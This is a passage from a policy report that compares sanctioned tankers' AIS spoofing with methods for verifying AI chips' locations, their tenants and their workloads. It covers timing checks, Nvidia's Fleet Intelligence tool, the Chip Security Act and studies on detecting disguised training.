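| On land | Depends where it lands | Passes, if the operator has looked at a chart |

The 1.1 km figure is based on one message every three minutes, the slowest normal rate. After ten hours, the second tanker could be more than 400 km from its reported position without sending an implausible message.

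Even the first tanker may escape step four. If its reports continue smoothly from the new place, the filter will probably settle on the new track within a few messages, and the anomalies could stop long before they fill 70% of a half-hour window. Turning AIS off for a while before the jump also helps a ship avoid detection. The New Konk stopped transmitting for ten days, long enough to reach southern China, so its reappearance there was plausible.

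The operator of the second tanker still has to bring the false track back to the real ship before sending true positions again, which is hard to do neatly. In March 2023 the track of the Tivy Gold jumped 400 miles, from a line of false positions off Bulgaria to the dock at Taman in Russia. Two days later it jumped back. SkyTruth thinks the spoofing software may have lapsed, or the port authorities may have insisted on a true signal.

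### Why a single false track is harder to find

Both methods rely on the fact that interference displaces many ships together. Raymaker and colleagues exclude any ship that shows an anomaly alone, and SeaSpoofFinder requires at least two affected ships. This is sensible for warning sailors about unreliable GPS, since a lone anomaly could come from a broken transponder or two ships sharing an MMSI. But when a sanctions evader falsifies one tanker's position, neighbouring ships show no matching anomaly, so both methods exclude the tanker.

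Raymaker and colleagues therefore had to estimate self-spoofing separately, by comparing the anomalous ships with American, EU and British sanctions lists. They found between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels that were probably self-spoofing. The low figure counts only ships with a full episode, in which 70% of reports were anomalous for half an hour, while the high figure counts any ship with at least one anomalous report. Even the high figure could be too low, because neither count detects a smooth false track. It may also include ships that did not spoof, since another vessel may have been using a sanctioned ship's MMSI.

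Groups of ships can also falsify their positions together, which makes interference and self-spoofing harder to tell apart. According to h.ua's *12 танкерів «тіньового флоту» РФ у Чорному морі синхронно підробляли AIS-координати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on an investigation by Lloyd's List Intelligence and University College London, at least 12 sanctioned Russian tankers in the Black Sea had used identical devices to send false positions. The devices reported each ship at a fixed point while it was hundreds of miles away, and all these reports came in at 08:13 UTC. Six of the ships were also broadcasting a second position. On 27 August 2026 one of them, the Pirop, appeared near the Bosporus and some 800 km away at once, as FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Evade Drones* (2026) also describes. The investigators think the aim was largely to protect the ships from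 Ukrainian attacks.

The six ships with two positions would fail the speed check. Clustering might then mistake them for victims of interference, but Raymaker and colleagues also look at the flags and types of the affected ships. Their zones typically contained ships of 30 flags and five types, whereas these were all tankers and nearly all had moved to the Russian flag within a year. The other six are harder to catch, because a ship frozen at one point passes every check, just like a ship at anchor. Its unchanging coordinates expose it, because a real ship at anchor swings and drifts, so its reported position varies slightly.

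### Why operators prefer false data to silence

Some operators broadcast false positions instead of simply switching off a ship's AIS. During the winter of 2024–25, the tanker Hyperion carried oil from Russia's Pacific ports to China, and around the times of these voyages its AIS showed clusters of positions on land near Vladivostok. Other ships on the same route at the same time looked normal, which points to self-spoofing.

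Raymaker and colleagues explain that insurers, ports and the societies that certify ships all treat a long AIS gap as a warning sign. Even a shadow-fleet tanker needs some insurance and a port that will admit it. If the tanker broadcasts false positions, its track shows no gap, so a compliance officer who looks only for gaps finds nothing. Hyperion's operator falsified positions only on the approaches to the port. This misled distant observers, such as regulators and commodity trackers, who rely on the AIS record. The operator wasn't trying to fool people near the port, who could see the ship. The United States, the EU, Britain and others listed Hyperion between January and July 2025, so the ship still had a fairly clean record to protect for at least part of the winter.

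gCaptain reported that by the end of that year Hyperion's operator had also switched the ship from the Gambian to the Russian flag in the Caribbean, to guard against American seizure, and that the ship crossed the Atlantic signalling a Russian oil port as its destination.

For a ship hiding its location, broadcasting false positions is better than going silent only as long as nobody checks them. A gap in the signal can have an innocent cause, such as poor reception, but there are few innocent reasons to broadcast 12,000 invented positions, as the tanker Ginza did in the Black Sea in early 2023.

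### Looking for the ship from space

A self-report is useful evidence only if an independent observation could contradict it. Without that check, an AIS track shows only what the ship's operator wanted to show, and a chip owner's claim about where its chips are has the same weakness. For ships, the most useful independent observations come from satellites.

Analysts check a ship's reported position against a radar satellite image taken at the same moment, in which the ship should appear as a bright spot. On 6 July 2025, at 02:39 UTC, the European radar satellite Sentinel-1 passed over the reported position of the tanker Skipper. The image showed nothing there, although the ship is 333 metres long and could hardly have been missed. When the Skipper later claimed to be drifting off Guyana, optical satellite images contradicted that position too, and a photograph published by the New York Times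 showed the ship at a Venezuelan oil terminal on 18 November.

SkyTruth and the non-profit Global Fishing Watch have automated the comparison for ships longer than 80 metres. Their system flags ships that are repeatedly missing from radar images at the positions they report. In early 2023 it flagged the Tivy Gold, the Ginza and two other tankers in the Black Sea. The Tivy Gold was missing from 11 images over about 34 days, or about one image every three days. That is often enough to expose a false track lasting weeks, but much less useful against an operator who, like Hyperion's, falsifies positions only while approaching port, because the whole visit can fall between two images.

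The opposite case, a bright spot with no AIS track, is weaker evidence. *DarkVesselNet* (2026), a study of detecting ships that are not broadcasting, lists the ordinary explanations. No receiver may have been in range, several ships may be close to one bright spot, and near the shore the software often mistakes other things for ships. The study treats such a detection as a reason for someone to look further and does not claim that the software can establish whether a ship is breaking the law.

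Unmatched radar signals are more informative in bulk. Jung (2025), in *Watching Trade from Space*, compared radar images of Russian ports with trade estimates based on AIS. The two moved together for three years before the 2022 sanctions. Afterwards, the radar measure rose to about 2.2 times its previous level relative to the AIS record at Baltic and Black Sea ports, but not at Russia's Pacific ports. This is consistent with a large shadow trade in the west. But the radar measure counts anything that moves in a port, including containers, and GPS interference is also heaviest in the Baltic and Black Sea, so some of the missing activity may belong to honest ships with scrambled positions. One of the two Sentinel-1 satellites had also failed in December 2021, which reduced coverage of Russian ports from 87% to 68%.

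Recognising a ship is a separate problem from finding it. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (2026) tested software that matches ships of at least 60 metres between two images of the same area by size, shape and position. In all but one pair of images, more than 80% of the software's matches were correct and it found more than 80% of the true matches. A match counted as correct if the two ships had the same type, size and location, even if they were different ships. Scores were lower when matches were checked against identities confirmed by AIS, especially in crowded anchorages where similar ships park side by side.

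Sharper satellite images do not always help identify a ship. In July 2024 the supertanker Oxis took on about a million barrels of Russian crude from another tanker at sea. Analysts knew the other ship was one of two belonging to Russia's state tanker company, but Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the two had the same dimensions and looked essentially identical from above. Optical satellites also need daylight and a clear sky.

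### Using the radio signal itself

The location of the antenna that receives a ship's AIS broadcast can reveal that the ship is reporting a false position. AIS is short-range, and 99% of messages reaching a shore antenna come from within 50 nautical miles. In 2023 an antenna at the Kerch Strait was receiving messages from the Ginza and the Tivy Gold that placed the ships 400 miles away, off Bulgaria and Romania. It was physically impossible for the antenna to receive messages from there, and its range gave SkyTruth a rough area to search. High-resolution images then showed a ship closely resembling the Ginza at the dock in Taman. The method requires a working antenna in the right place, and the one at Kerch stopped working in March 2023.

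Satellites can also pick up a ship's other radio emissions, such as those of its navigation equipment, which continue when AIS is off. A commercial operator can typically locate a source to within about 1 km in any weather, and its satellites return about every three hours. The signals do not include the ship's name, so analysts have to match each detection to an AIS track. If no track fits, the ship may be hiding its position.

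Grimm, Jongman and colleagues (2026), in *Pairing AIS with RF*, measured how well this matching works. They had no access to commercial detections, so they simulated some by taking the AIS tracks of cargo ships off the United States and shifting the positions by about 1 km on average. They tested 4,942 detections that had at least two ships close enough to be the source. Choosing at random would have been right 41% of the time. A simple rule that chose the track nearest in space and time was right 90% of the time, compared with 86% for an elaborate statistical model.

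The harder test was to recognise detections from ships with no AIS track. For 70% of these, no other ship was near enough to be confused with them. For the rest, the simple rule's score correctly distinguished a random detection of a hidden ship from a random detection of a broadcasting ship about 90% of the time. Real results would probably be worse, because Grimm and colleagues removed ships with patchy or implausible tracks, and their simulated satellites never missed a ship or reported one that wasn't there.

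Abdul Razak and colleagues instead used the radio signal to check a ship's identity. Small imperfections in each transmitter's electronics distort its signal, and editing the message does not change the distortion. The team recorded ships in the Bosporus, trained software to recognise each ship's transmitter, and tested it on traffic recorded at least ten days later. Given 50 messages from a stream, the software caught 88.8% of transmitters it had not been trained to recognise and wrongly flagged 5.3% of known ships. The distortions drift over time, and without recalibration it would have wrongly flagged 20.9%.

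A false-alarm rate of 5.3% is still high where most ships are honest. If 1,000 ships pass and ten are impostors, the software catches about nine of them and also flags about 52 honest ships, so roughly one alarm in seven is correct. The software also wouldn't catch a ship sending false coordinates from its own transmitter, as the Skipper did, because the fingerprint would be genuine.

### Draught and port records

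Draught is how deep a ship sits in the water. Crews type it into AIS by hand, so they can misreport it, but a photograph or a port's own measurement can contradict them. A loaded supertanker sits roughly ten metres deeper than an empty one. If a tanker's AIS data shows it drifting empty off Guyana for a month and it then turns up fully loaded, it must have taken on cargo during that month, so an investigator knows which period to search for a terminal visit.

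Port records can show what cargo a ship carried, but the ports that matter most disclose the least. Russian ports have never published trade statistics, so investigators often have to work backwards from the port of delivery. Ships can also deceive the officials who supply those records, as the inspections of ships with stolen identities showed.

The tanker Katsuyama, one of the four that SkyTruth's system flagged in the Black Sea, broadcast false positions for more than a month in 2023. It then loaded at Taman with its AIS working normally and sailed to India. Records at the port of Kandla show that on 5 May it delivered 34,500 tonnes of sunflower oil, which the sanctions on Russian petroleum do not cover. SkyTruth never found out what the ship had been doing while it broadcast false positions.

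## Checking where chips and users are

Locating a tanker also locates its crew and cargo, but an AI chip's user may be thousands of kilometres from the chip. Regulators therefore have to locate chips and users separately, and they have much better tools for locating chips.

The US Congress is worried about where both chips and their users are. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, opened a hearing on 3 December by citing reports that American chips were reaching Chinese-owned companies and that Chinese developers were remotely using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the senators "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In 2025 he had said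 that there was no evidence of any diversion, a remark that Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quoted and disputed.

### Timing a signed message

GPS does not help much with chips. Its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls, and they are easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compared several alternatives and judged that methods based on delay were the most promising. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the basic exchange:

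1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge. This should be a fresh random number, so that nobody can prepare the reply in advance.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key that no other chip has, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which establishes which chip replied, and records how long the reply took.
4. The server converts that time into a distance. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further.

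If the round trip takes time *t* and the signal travels at speed *v*, the chip is at most ½ × *t* × *v* away. Light in glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within about 1,000 km. Microwave links and lasers between satellites carry signals faster than glass does, but no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. A 10-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within 1,500 km, whatever the type of link.

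Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. Hainan, China's southern island province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore. A signal would take at least 13 milliseconds to get there and back at the speed of light, and about 20 by fibre. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Hainan and everywhere in China further north.

A fast reply proves that a chip is near, because its owner can add delay but can't remove it. A slow reply proves very little. A chip that really is in Kuala Lumpur would take over 100 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore if its traffic passed through Tokyo. A regulator should treat a slow reply as a reason to try another server or ask questions, not as proof of smuggling.

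This is a big improvement on AIS, because the landmark server never relies on the location the chip reports. The nearest maritime equivalent is the antenna at the Kerch Strait, which could not have received a signal from 400 miles away, whatever coordinates the signal contained.

### What trials have found

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, rented chips as customers and used timing to check whether each machine was where the provider advertised.

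In their crude first attempt, they timed messages between a machine advertised as being in Sofia and 30 known points around the world. The tightest limit was a circle with a radius of 3,168 km. The results were consistent with Reykjavik as well as Sofia, but they ruled out nine of 11 decoy cities, including New York and Singapore.

They then used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices, to time messages towards a rented Nvidia B200. The nearest device got its reply in 0.79 milliseconds, so the chip was at most 79 km away. Combining measurements from 168 devices placed the chip within 44 km of the advertised data centre and ruled out all 11 decoys. For an older chip with no device that close, the tightest circle was 298 km. Accuracy depended mostly on how near the devices were.

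Alpay and Alpay excluded one more device because it had reported a reply in under a millisecond from a place too far away for that to be possible. Its registered location was probably wrong. Location checks that use a landmark server are therefore only as reliable as the evidence of where that server is.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University puts the accuracy of such methods at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At that accuracy, they can show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but they can't reliably show whether it is in Singapore or across a narrow strait in the Malaysian state of Johor, or which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

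### How an owner could cheat

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that an owner could make a chip look closer than it is by using fast private fibre. This works if the server measuring the distance assumes ordinary internet speeds. If it assumed that traffic covers 100 km per millisecond, for example, it would convert a 10-millisecond round trip to 500 km, but a chip on a straight private line could be 1,000 km away. Using the physical speed limit instead prevents this but gives a larger circle of possible locations.

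Stealing the key is more serious, because an owner who extracted it could ship the chip to China and leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia to sign the replies, much as a tanker can sail under a scrapped ship's number. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, think that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract the key. They propose recognising each chip by small physical differences in its hardware, a method that re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests.

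Alpay and Alpay fingerprint a chip by measuring how long each part of it takes to reach its memory. The pattern barely changed during six hours at full load, and software told two chips apart every time, but those chips were different products. A regulator needs to distinguish chips of the same model, which is harder, although the paper cites earlier work that did so on other GPUs.

A smuggler can also never switch the chip on where a landmark server could reach it. Regulators can't use timing to locate a chip in a crate or a warehouse, and smuggling usually happens in transit. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want a central registry of chips and their declared locations. A chip exported to Malaysia that never responded from there would then stand out, as a tanker does when its AIS signal stops.

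Their comparison of methods shows why they recommend using several together:

| Method | Avellar and Grunewald's rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | Low | Forged papers |
| Inspecting the data centre | High | Expensive and intrusive |
| Inspecting by live video | Medium | Staged or AI-generated footage |
| Asking the owner to send in randomly chosen chips | High | Needs a registry and secure places to receive chips |
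| Timing signed messages | High | Works only once the chips are running |

Inspectors can be fooled too. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly filled a site with dummy servers carrying copied serial-number stickers, and one allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. Port inspectors made a similar mistake when they cleared tankers that were using the identities of scrapped ships. A timed message would have exposed the dummies, because a dummy server has no working chip to sign the reply.

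Random recalls are the most unusual method on the list, but a fairly good one. BIS would name particular chips and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to an American embassy or consulate. If a tenth of a large data centre's chips were missing, a recall of 30 chosen at random would include at least one missing chip about 96% of the time. Data centres routinely swap out faulty chips, so the disruption would be small.

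### Nvidia's tool

Engineers have already demonstrated delay-based verification on H100s, using servers rented from Google. IAPS researchers estimated that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop. A worldwide network of 100 to 500 landmark servers, at roughly $25,000 each, would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and both sums are trivial for Nvidia.

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software to estimate which country a chip was in, partly from how long the chip took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. According to TechInformed's summary, Nvidia had shown the software privately to customers. Nvidia described the software as optional, and its announcement focused on monitoring temperature, power use and performance.

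On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require the previously optional tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, for "non-US Neocloud providers". A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold. Voltgrid News pointed out that Nvidia had not given a start date, listed the chips covered or explained what would happen to operators who declined.

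Older chips are harder to verify. Fleet Intelligence can monitor Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but according to Converge Digest it supports signed identity checks only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Unsigned data from an H100 is closer to an AIS broadcast, because the operator who supplies it can alter it. In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive told senators that the tool would help to detect smuggling but that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

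### The Chip Security Act

Congress may make some form of checking mandatory. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism on exported advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to the *Chip Security Act* page on the bill tracker wtfvote.us.

In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026) reported that the bill was likely to go into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Negotiators were still working on it in November and expected to publish the final text in December.

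The bill requires less than the name suggests. It would let the department choose the mechanism, and timed messages are only one option. An earlier version, set out in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also allowed periodic audits of the chips' destination, or periodic certificates from an American company that it could account for its chips.

Rehman (2026), a blogger who supports the bill's aim, adds in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so an owner could move evidence before the inspectors arrived. Rehman also objects that the committee's version gives the department a year to act, instead of the original 180 days.

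The American chip industry opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's staff had privately told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But about two weeks later Nvidia made its own tool compulsory for some customers, which largely settles whether its newest chips can be tracked.

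The stronger objection is about security and trust. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether its chips contained backdoors. Nvidia denied that they did and argued that backdoors and "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely, are bad ideas. It also worries that foreign customers who distrust tracked chips will buy from rivals such as Huawei.

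Supporters reply that a timed message needs neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, and does not expose the data on the chip. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from an advocacy group that backs the bill, goes further, saying the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring them. Even so, the objection applies much more to a kill switch than to a signed reply. Nvidia has also published the code of the Fleet Intelligence agent that customers install, so suspicious customers can inspect it. They still have to accept that an American company, and perhaps the American government, will know where their chips are.

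### Chips in Johor, tenant in Hangzhou

Suppose a data centre in Johor has lawfully imported 1,000 H100s. A landmark server in Singapore sends a message to each chip and gets a reply within a millisecond, so each chip is within 100 km of the server by fibre. Nobody has tampered with the chips or the server, and the result is correct.

A developer in Hangzhou, about 3,600 km away, has rented all 1,000 chips through a Malaysian front company. Under the November 2026 rule, the data centre needs a licence for this. The location check would not reveal the breach, because the chips are where they should be.

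Location verification is therefore much more useful for detecting smuggled chips than for detecting remote access. The Megaspeed case involves suspicions that chips went to China and that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access. If every Megaspeed processor replied from a permitted country, that would be strong evidence against the first suspicion but would not address the second.

A provider cannot reliably locate its customers by timing them in the same way, because it times only the computer at the other end of the connection. A reply from Hangzhou to Johor would take at least 36 milliseconds by fibre, but the developer can rent a cheap server in Singapore, control it from Hangzhou and connect to the data centre through it. The provider then measures the distance to the server in Singapore.

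Making a person respond doesn't solve the problem, because people take about 200 milliseconds to react to something on a screen, long enough for a signal in fibre to travel to the opposite side of the Earth and back.

### Clues to where a user is

Providers are left with indirect clues:

| Clue | What it shows | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | The country of the last network the traffic passed through | A relay elsewhere hides the user's own network; some companies route all their offices through one country |
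| Payment country | Where the payer has a bank account | A local subsidiary or reseller can pay |
| Language and time-zone settings | How someone set up the computer | The user can change them in seconds |
| Working hours | Roughly which time zone people work in | Several countries share a time zone, and automated jobs run all night |

A relay is any machine that passes traffic on and replaces the user's network address with its own, such as the cheap server in Singapore or a commercial virtual private network (VPN). The provider can often still tell what kind of network the address belongs to, because commercial databases distinguish home broadband, company networks, hosting firms and known VPNs. If a customer says it is a Malaysian engineering firm but its staff connect only from a hosting firm's addresses, the provider should ask why. There may be a good reason, since many companies use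 VPNs for security.

Language settings are the weakest clue. Millions of people in Singapore and Malaysia read Chinese, so a provider that treated them all as suspects would be unfair and usually wrong.

Working hours don't show whether an account's staff are in China, Malaysia or Singapore, because all three countries keep the same time. Holidays are more informative. China takes most of the first week of October off and makes up for some of its holidays by declaring certain weekend days to be working days. Malaysia does neither. An account whose staff are inactive in early October, log in on China's extra working days and work through Malaysia's national day on 31 August probably has its staff in China. The provider needs most of a year's records to see this pattern, and it must count logins and other human actions, because training jobs run through holidays.

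No single clue is good enough, but several together can be. For example, suppose that 2% of a provider's customers are fronts for restricted companies, and that each of three independent clues is five times as common among fronts as among honest customers. One clue raises the chance that a customer is a front from 2% to about 9%. Two raise it to 34%, and all three raise it to 72%.

That calculation assumes that the clues are independent, which they are not when the evader is careful. Working through a remote computer in Singapore changes the network address, the language and the time zone at once, so a provider that checks all three learns little more than it would from checking one. It learns more by combining clues that take separate effort to fake, such as the holiday pattern and the source of payment.

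Evaders also have to be careful every time. If an engineer logs in directly from Hangzhou even once because the relay is down, the provider's logs will record it. The Tivy Gold's false track seems to have lapsed in a similar way at the dock in Taman. A provider that looks only at the most recent login would miss an earlier lapse, so it should search an account's whole history for exceptions.

Whether a licence is necessary depends on where the customer is headquartered, not where its users are. A German manufacturer does not become a restricted customer because one of its engineers works in Hangzhou, and a Beijing developer is still restricted if its engineers log in from Singapore. Logins from China are best treated as a reason to look harder at who owns the customer.

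### Which data centre's records to examine

Supporters of location verification respond to the Hangzhou example by arguing that finding a hidden tenant requires examining customer records, and BIS cannot examine every data centre's. If BIS knows which data centres hold the chips, it knows which ones to ask for their records.

The reply is good because the rule's threshold depends on the number of chips. A site with 300 H100s cannot exceed it alone, whoever its customers are, although it might as one of several linked sites. A registry of chip locations would let BIS set aside most small operators and start with those that could break the rule. It would also reveal data centres BIS did not know about, including ones that had bought their chips second-hand.

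But timed messages would locate a chip only to within 20 miles, which is not enough to identify the building where data centres cluster together, as they do in Johor. The registry would have to name the building, and the timing would confirm only that the entry was roughly right. Nvidia's announcement describes Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits, and it does not mention the customers' tenants. BIS would still have to get records of those tenants from the operator, who may be in a country whose government does not want to help. Those records may also name only the Malaysian front company.

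## Finding hidden end users, resale and split purchases

A front company can prepare its papers to pass inspection, but its conduct is harder to fake, because the oil still has to reach a refinery and an AI developer still has to use the computing. Ship analysts look for the moment when a cargo changes hands, and cloud providers can similarly look for computing use that does not fit the customer who ordered it.

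### How oil changes ships

In a ship-to-ship transfer, two tankers tie up side by side at sea and the crews pump cargo from one to the other, which takes roughly a day for a large cargo. Most transfers are lawful. The biggest tankers are too deep for many ports, so their crews unload into smaller tankers offshore.

Evaders use ship-to-ship transfers to hide where a cargo was loaded. A tanker from Iran transfers its oil to a second tanker off Malaysia, which delivers it to China without having been near Iran. The seller can then issue a new bill of lading, the document that records what a ship loaded and where, naming Malaysia instead of Iran. If the second tanker already holds other oil, the cargoes mix and the seller can describe the result as a Malaysian blend. Chinese customs recorded imports of about 1.4 million barrels of Malaysian crude a day in 2024, although Malaysia pumps only around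 half a million. Analysts generally attribute the difference to relabelled oil, most of it Iranian.

A ship-to-ship transfer leaves traces even when the paperwork looks good. Global Fishing Watch's software, for example, flags any two vessels that stay within 500 metres of each other for at least two hours at under two knots, away from an anchorage. If one ship has unloaded into the other, its draught should decrease and the other's should increase. If one crew has switched off AIS, the map shows only the other ship drifting in open water for a day or more, which analysts call loitering. Detours are a similar clue. The voyage from the Persian Gulf to eastern China takes about three weeks, so an analyst would question one that took seven.

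Satellite images can reveal a transfer even when neither ship is broadcasting its position on AIS. In *Automatic Detection of Dark Ship-to-Ship Transfers*, Ballinger (2024) trained software to recognise ships lying side by side and compared the results with AIS data. The method found more than 400 suspected transfers in the Kerch Strait since 2022.

### From clues to a risk score

Banks and insurers can't study every ship by hand, so data companies reduce the clues to a score. They mostly keep their weights secret, but invented ones are enough to show the method:

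| Event in the past year | Points |
|---|---|
| Transfer with a ship on a sanctions list | 35 |
| AIS gap of over 12 hours near a sanctioned terminal | 30 |
| Ten days' loitering with no port call | 15 |
| New flag and new manager within six months | 15 |
| Ship more than 20 years old | 5 |

Suppose a bank reviews any ship that scores 50 points or more. An old tanker that has a new flag and has loitered scores 35, so it passes. If it has also met a ship on a sanctions list, it scores 70 and the bank reviews it.

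Adding points in this way exaggerates the evidence when one event produces several clues. A crew that goes silent, waits and then transfers oil has done one suspicious thing but gets points for all three steps. A score that covers only one transfer back is also easy to evade by using a third tanker, which has never met a listed ship, for the last leg.

The published 90% accuracy for matching a satellite's radio detection to the right ship is a fair guide for silent ships under way, but too high for ships in a transfer. Grimm and colleagues got that figure by testing a simple rule after dropping every ship whose track averaged under 5 km an hour, which would exclude a tanker drifting beside another for a day. Their original model was right only 78% of the time, and its mistakes were biased towards ships that barely moved. A location error of about 1 km also makes it impossible to tell apart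 two ships moored together.

### What a provider can see without reading customer data

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what cloud providers already record and how easily a customer could falsify it.

| Record | Examples | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, card, network address | Yes, much of it |
| Billing | Type of chip, number reserved, hours used | Hardly at all |
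| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Only by changing the work, probably at a cost in speed |
| Individual machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Only by changing the work, probably at a cost in speed |
| The work itself | Code, training data | The provider does not normally look |

Providers can calculate from billing records alone the most computing an account could have used, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the hours used. Heim and colleagues want providers to record both this total and the rate of computing, since a customer could train part of a model with one provider and continue with another. Neither total would look alarming, but the rate would still show that the customer was capable of a large training run.

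The other records help to distinguish training a model from running one. In training, thousands of chips repeatedly perform the same step and exchange results, usually at a steady load for weeks, with little traffic to the outside world. When a company runs a finished model for the public, requests arrive unevenly and replies flow out all day. Numerical precision is less useful for telling the two apart. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reject the idea that training needs more precise numbers than running a model, because developers have trained large models in 8-bit numbers.

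The November 2026 rule counts both kinds of work, so a provider needs only the number of chips and the customer's name to apply the threshold. Classifying the work is useful mainly for checking what the customer has told the provider. If a film studio says it renders animation, but the chips on its account train a language model around the clock, the provider has a good reason to ask who is really using them. The rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems gives providers another reason to classify the work. But the published tests have mostly tried to separate training from other work, which would not show whether a model recommends videos or writes code.

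### How reliable the classification is

The evidence in 2024 was encouraging but limited. Heim and colleagues cited software that had sorted AI workloads into ten model types with 95% accuracy, using records of more than 3,000 jobs from a university computing centre. They doubted it would be as accurate in commercial use. The researchers who built such datasets had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of machine, and nobody had tried to hide what they were running. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

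Four studies in 2026 tested the idea against attempts to cheat. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They ran 162 workloads on nine kinds of chip, then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining their detection software to recognize them. On disguises it had not been trained on, the software was right about 92% of the time on average, but it caught less than 90% in five of the 20 families of disguise.

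In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. Training, unlike running a model, includes a stage in which the chip updates the model's stored numbers. Memory speed limits that stage, so power use briefly dips. The hardest disguise to catch was training that changes only a small part of the model and hides the updates among ordinary requests. Adding a test for the dip raised detection of that disguise to at least 98%.

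Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether a power meter on a whole building could detect AI training. Training chips alternate between calculating and communicating about once a second, which gives the building's power use a rhythm that their software tracks as it drifts. An operator can blur the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each step, but in small-scale training this took 93–267% more computing to reach the same result. All the power data was simulated, and any other machinery with a similar cycle would also set off the detector.

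In the fourth study, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded a chip's current during the work an operator had declared. The software flagged any current that didn't match, so it needed no examples of cheating.

| Study | Undisguised training | Training in disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% of workloads sorted correctly, 3.06% false alarms | 43–87% accuracy in the hardest cases |
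| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% of workloads sorted correctly | At least 99% caught for three disguises, 48–88% for the fourth before the extra test |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% caught, 1% false alarms | For the best disguise, as few as 27% of five-minute samples caught, but at least 87% of day-long runs |
| Kimpson | At least 99.9% of five-second samples flagged | The same, and all 188 hidden episodes in continuous monitoring |

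Detection works better for large customers than the worst figures suggest. Rahman and Tajdari caught at least 99.6% of the training that ran across several chips, though they used no more than eight chips at a time. The four methods of disguise in Gargiulo and Kulp's study also cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so a customer renting 750 H100s would get the useful output of about 230 to 540.

Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of watching one chip. If each of 758 chips had the same rate, there would be about 2,000 false alarms a day. It would be sensible to ignore alarms from single chips, since a large training job uses many at once, but nobody has yet tested that on a cluster.

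A cloud tenant normally can't alter the readings a provider takes from its own machines, but an operator hiding a tenant from BIS can. That operator's readings are no more reliable than an AIS track, so a regulator would need its own sensor. Even that sensor can fail undetected. Kimpson found that if an operator hid 90 seconds of training in a recording of about half an hour of legitimate work, the monitor later missed one kind of hidden training completely and raised no extra alarms.

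None of these methods identifies the tenant. A training run in Johor draws the same current whether the customer is in Paris or Hangzhou.

### The chain from chip owner to tenant

Resale can hide a cloud customer much as a ship-to-ship transfer can hide a cargo's origin, because the new bill of lading traces the cargo back only to the place of transfer. Each contract in the chain from chip owner to operator to reseller to tenant names only the two parties to it, so the operator's records may identify the reseller but not the tenant. The November 2026 rule covers computing supplied "directly or indirectly", so it still applies when a Chinese tenant buys through a reseller.

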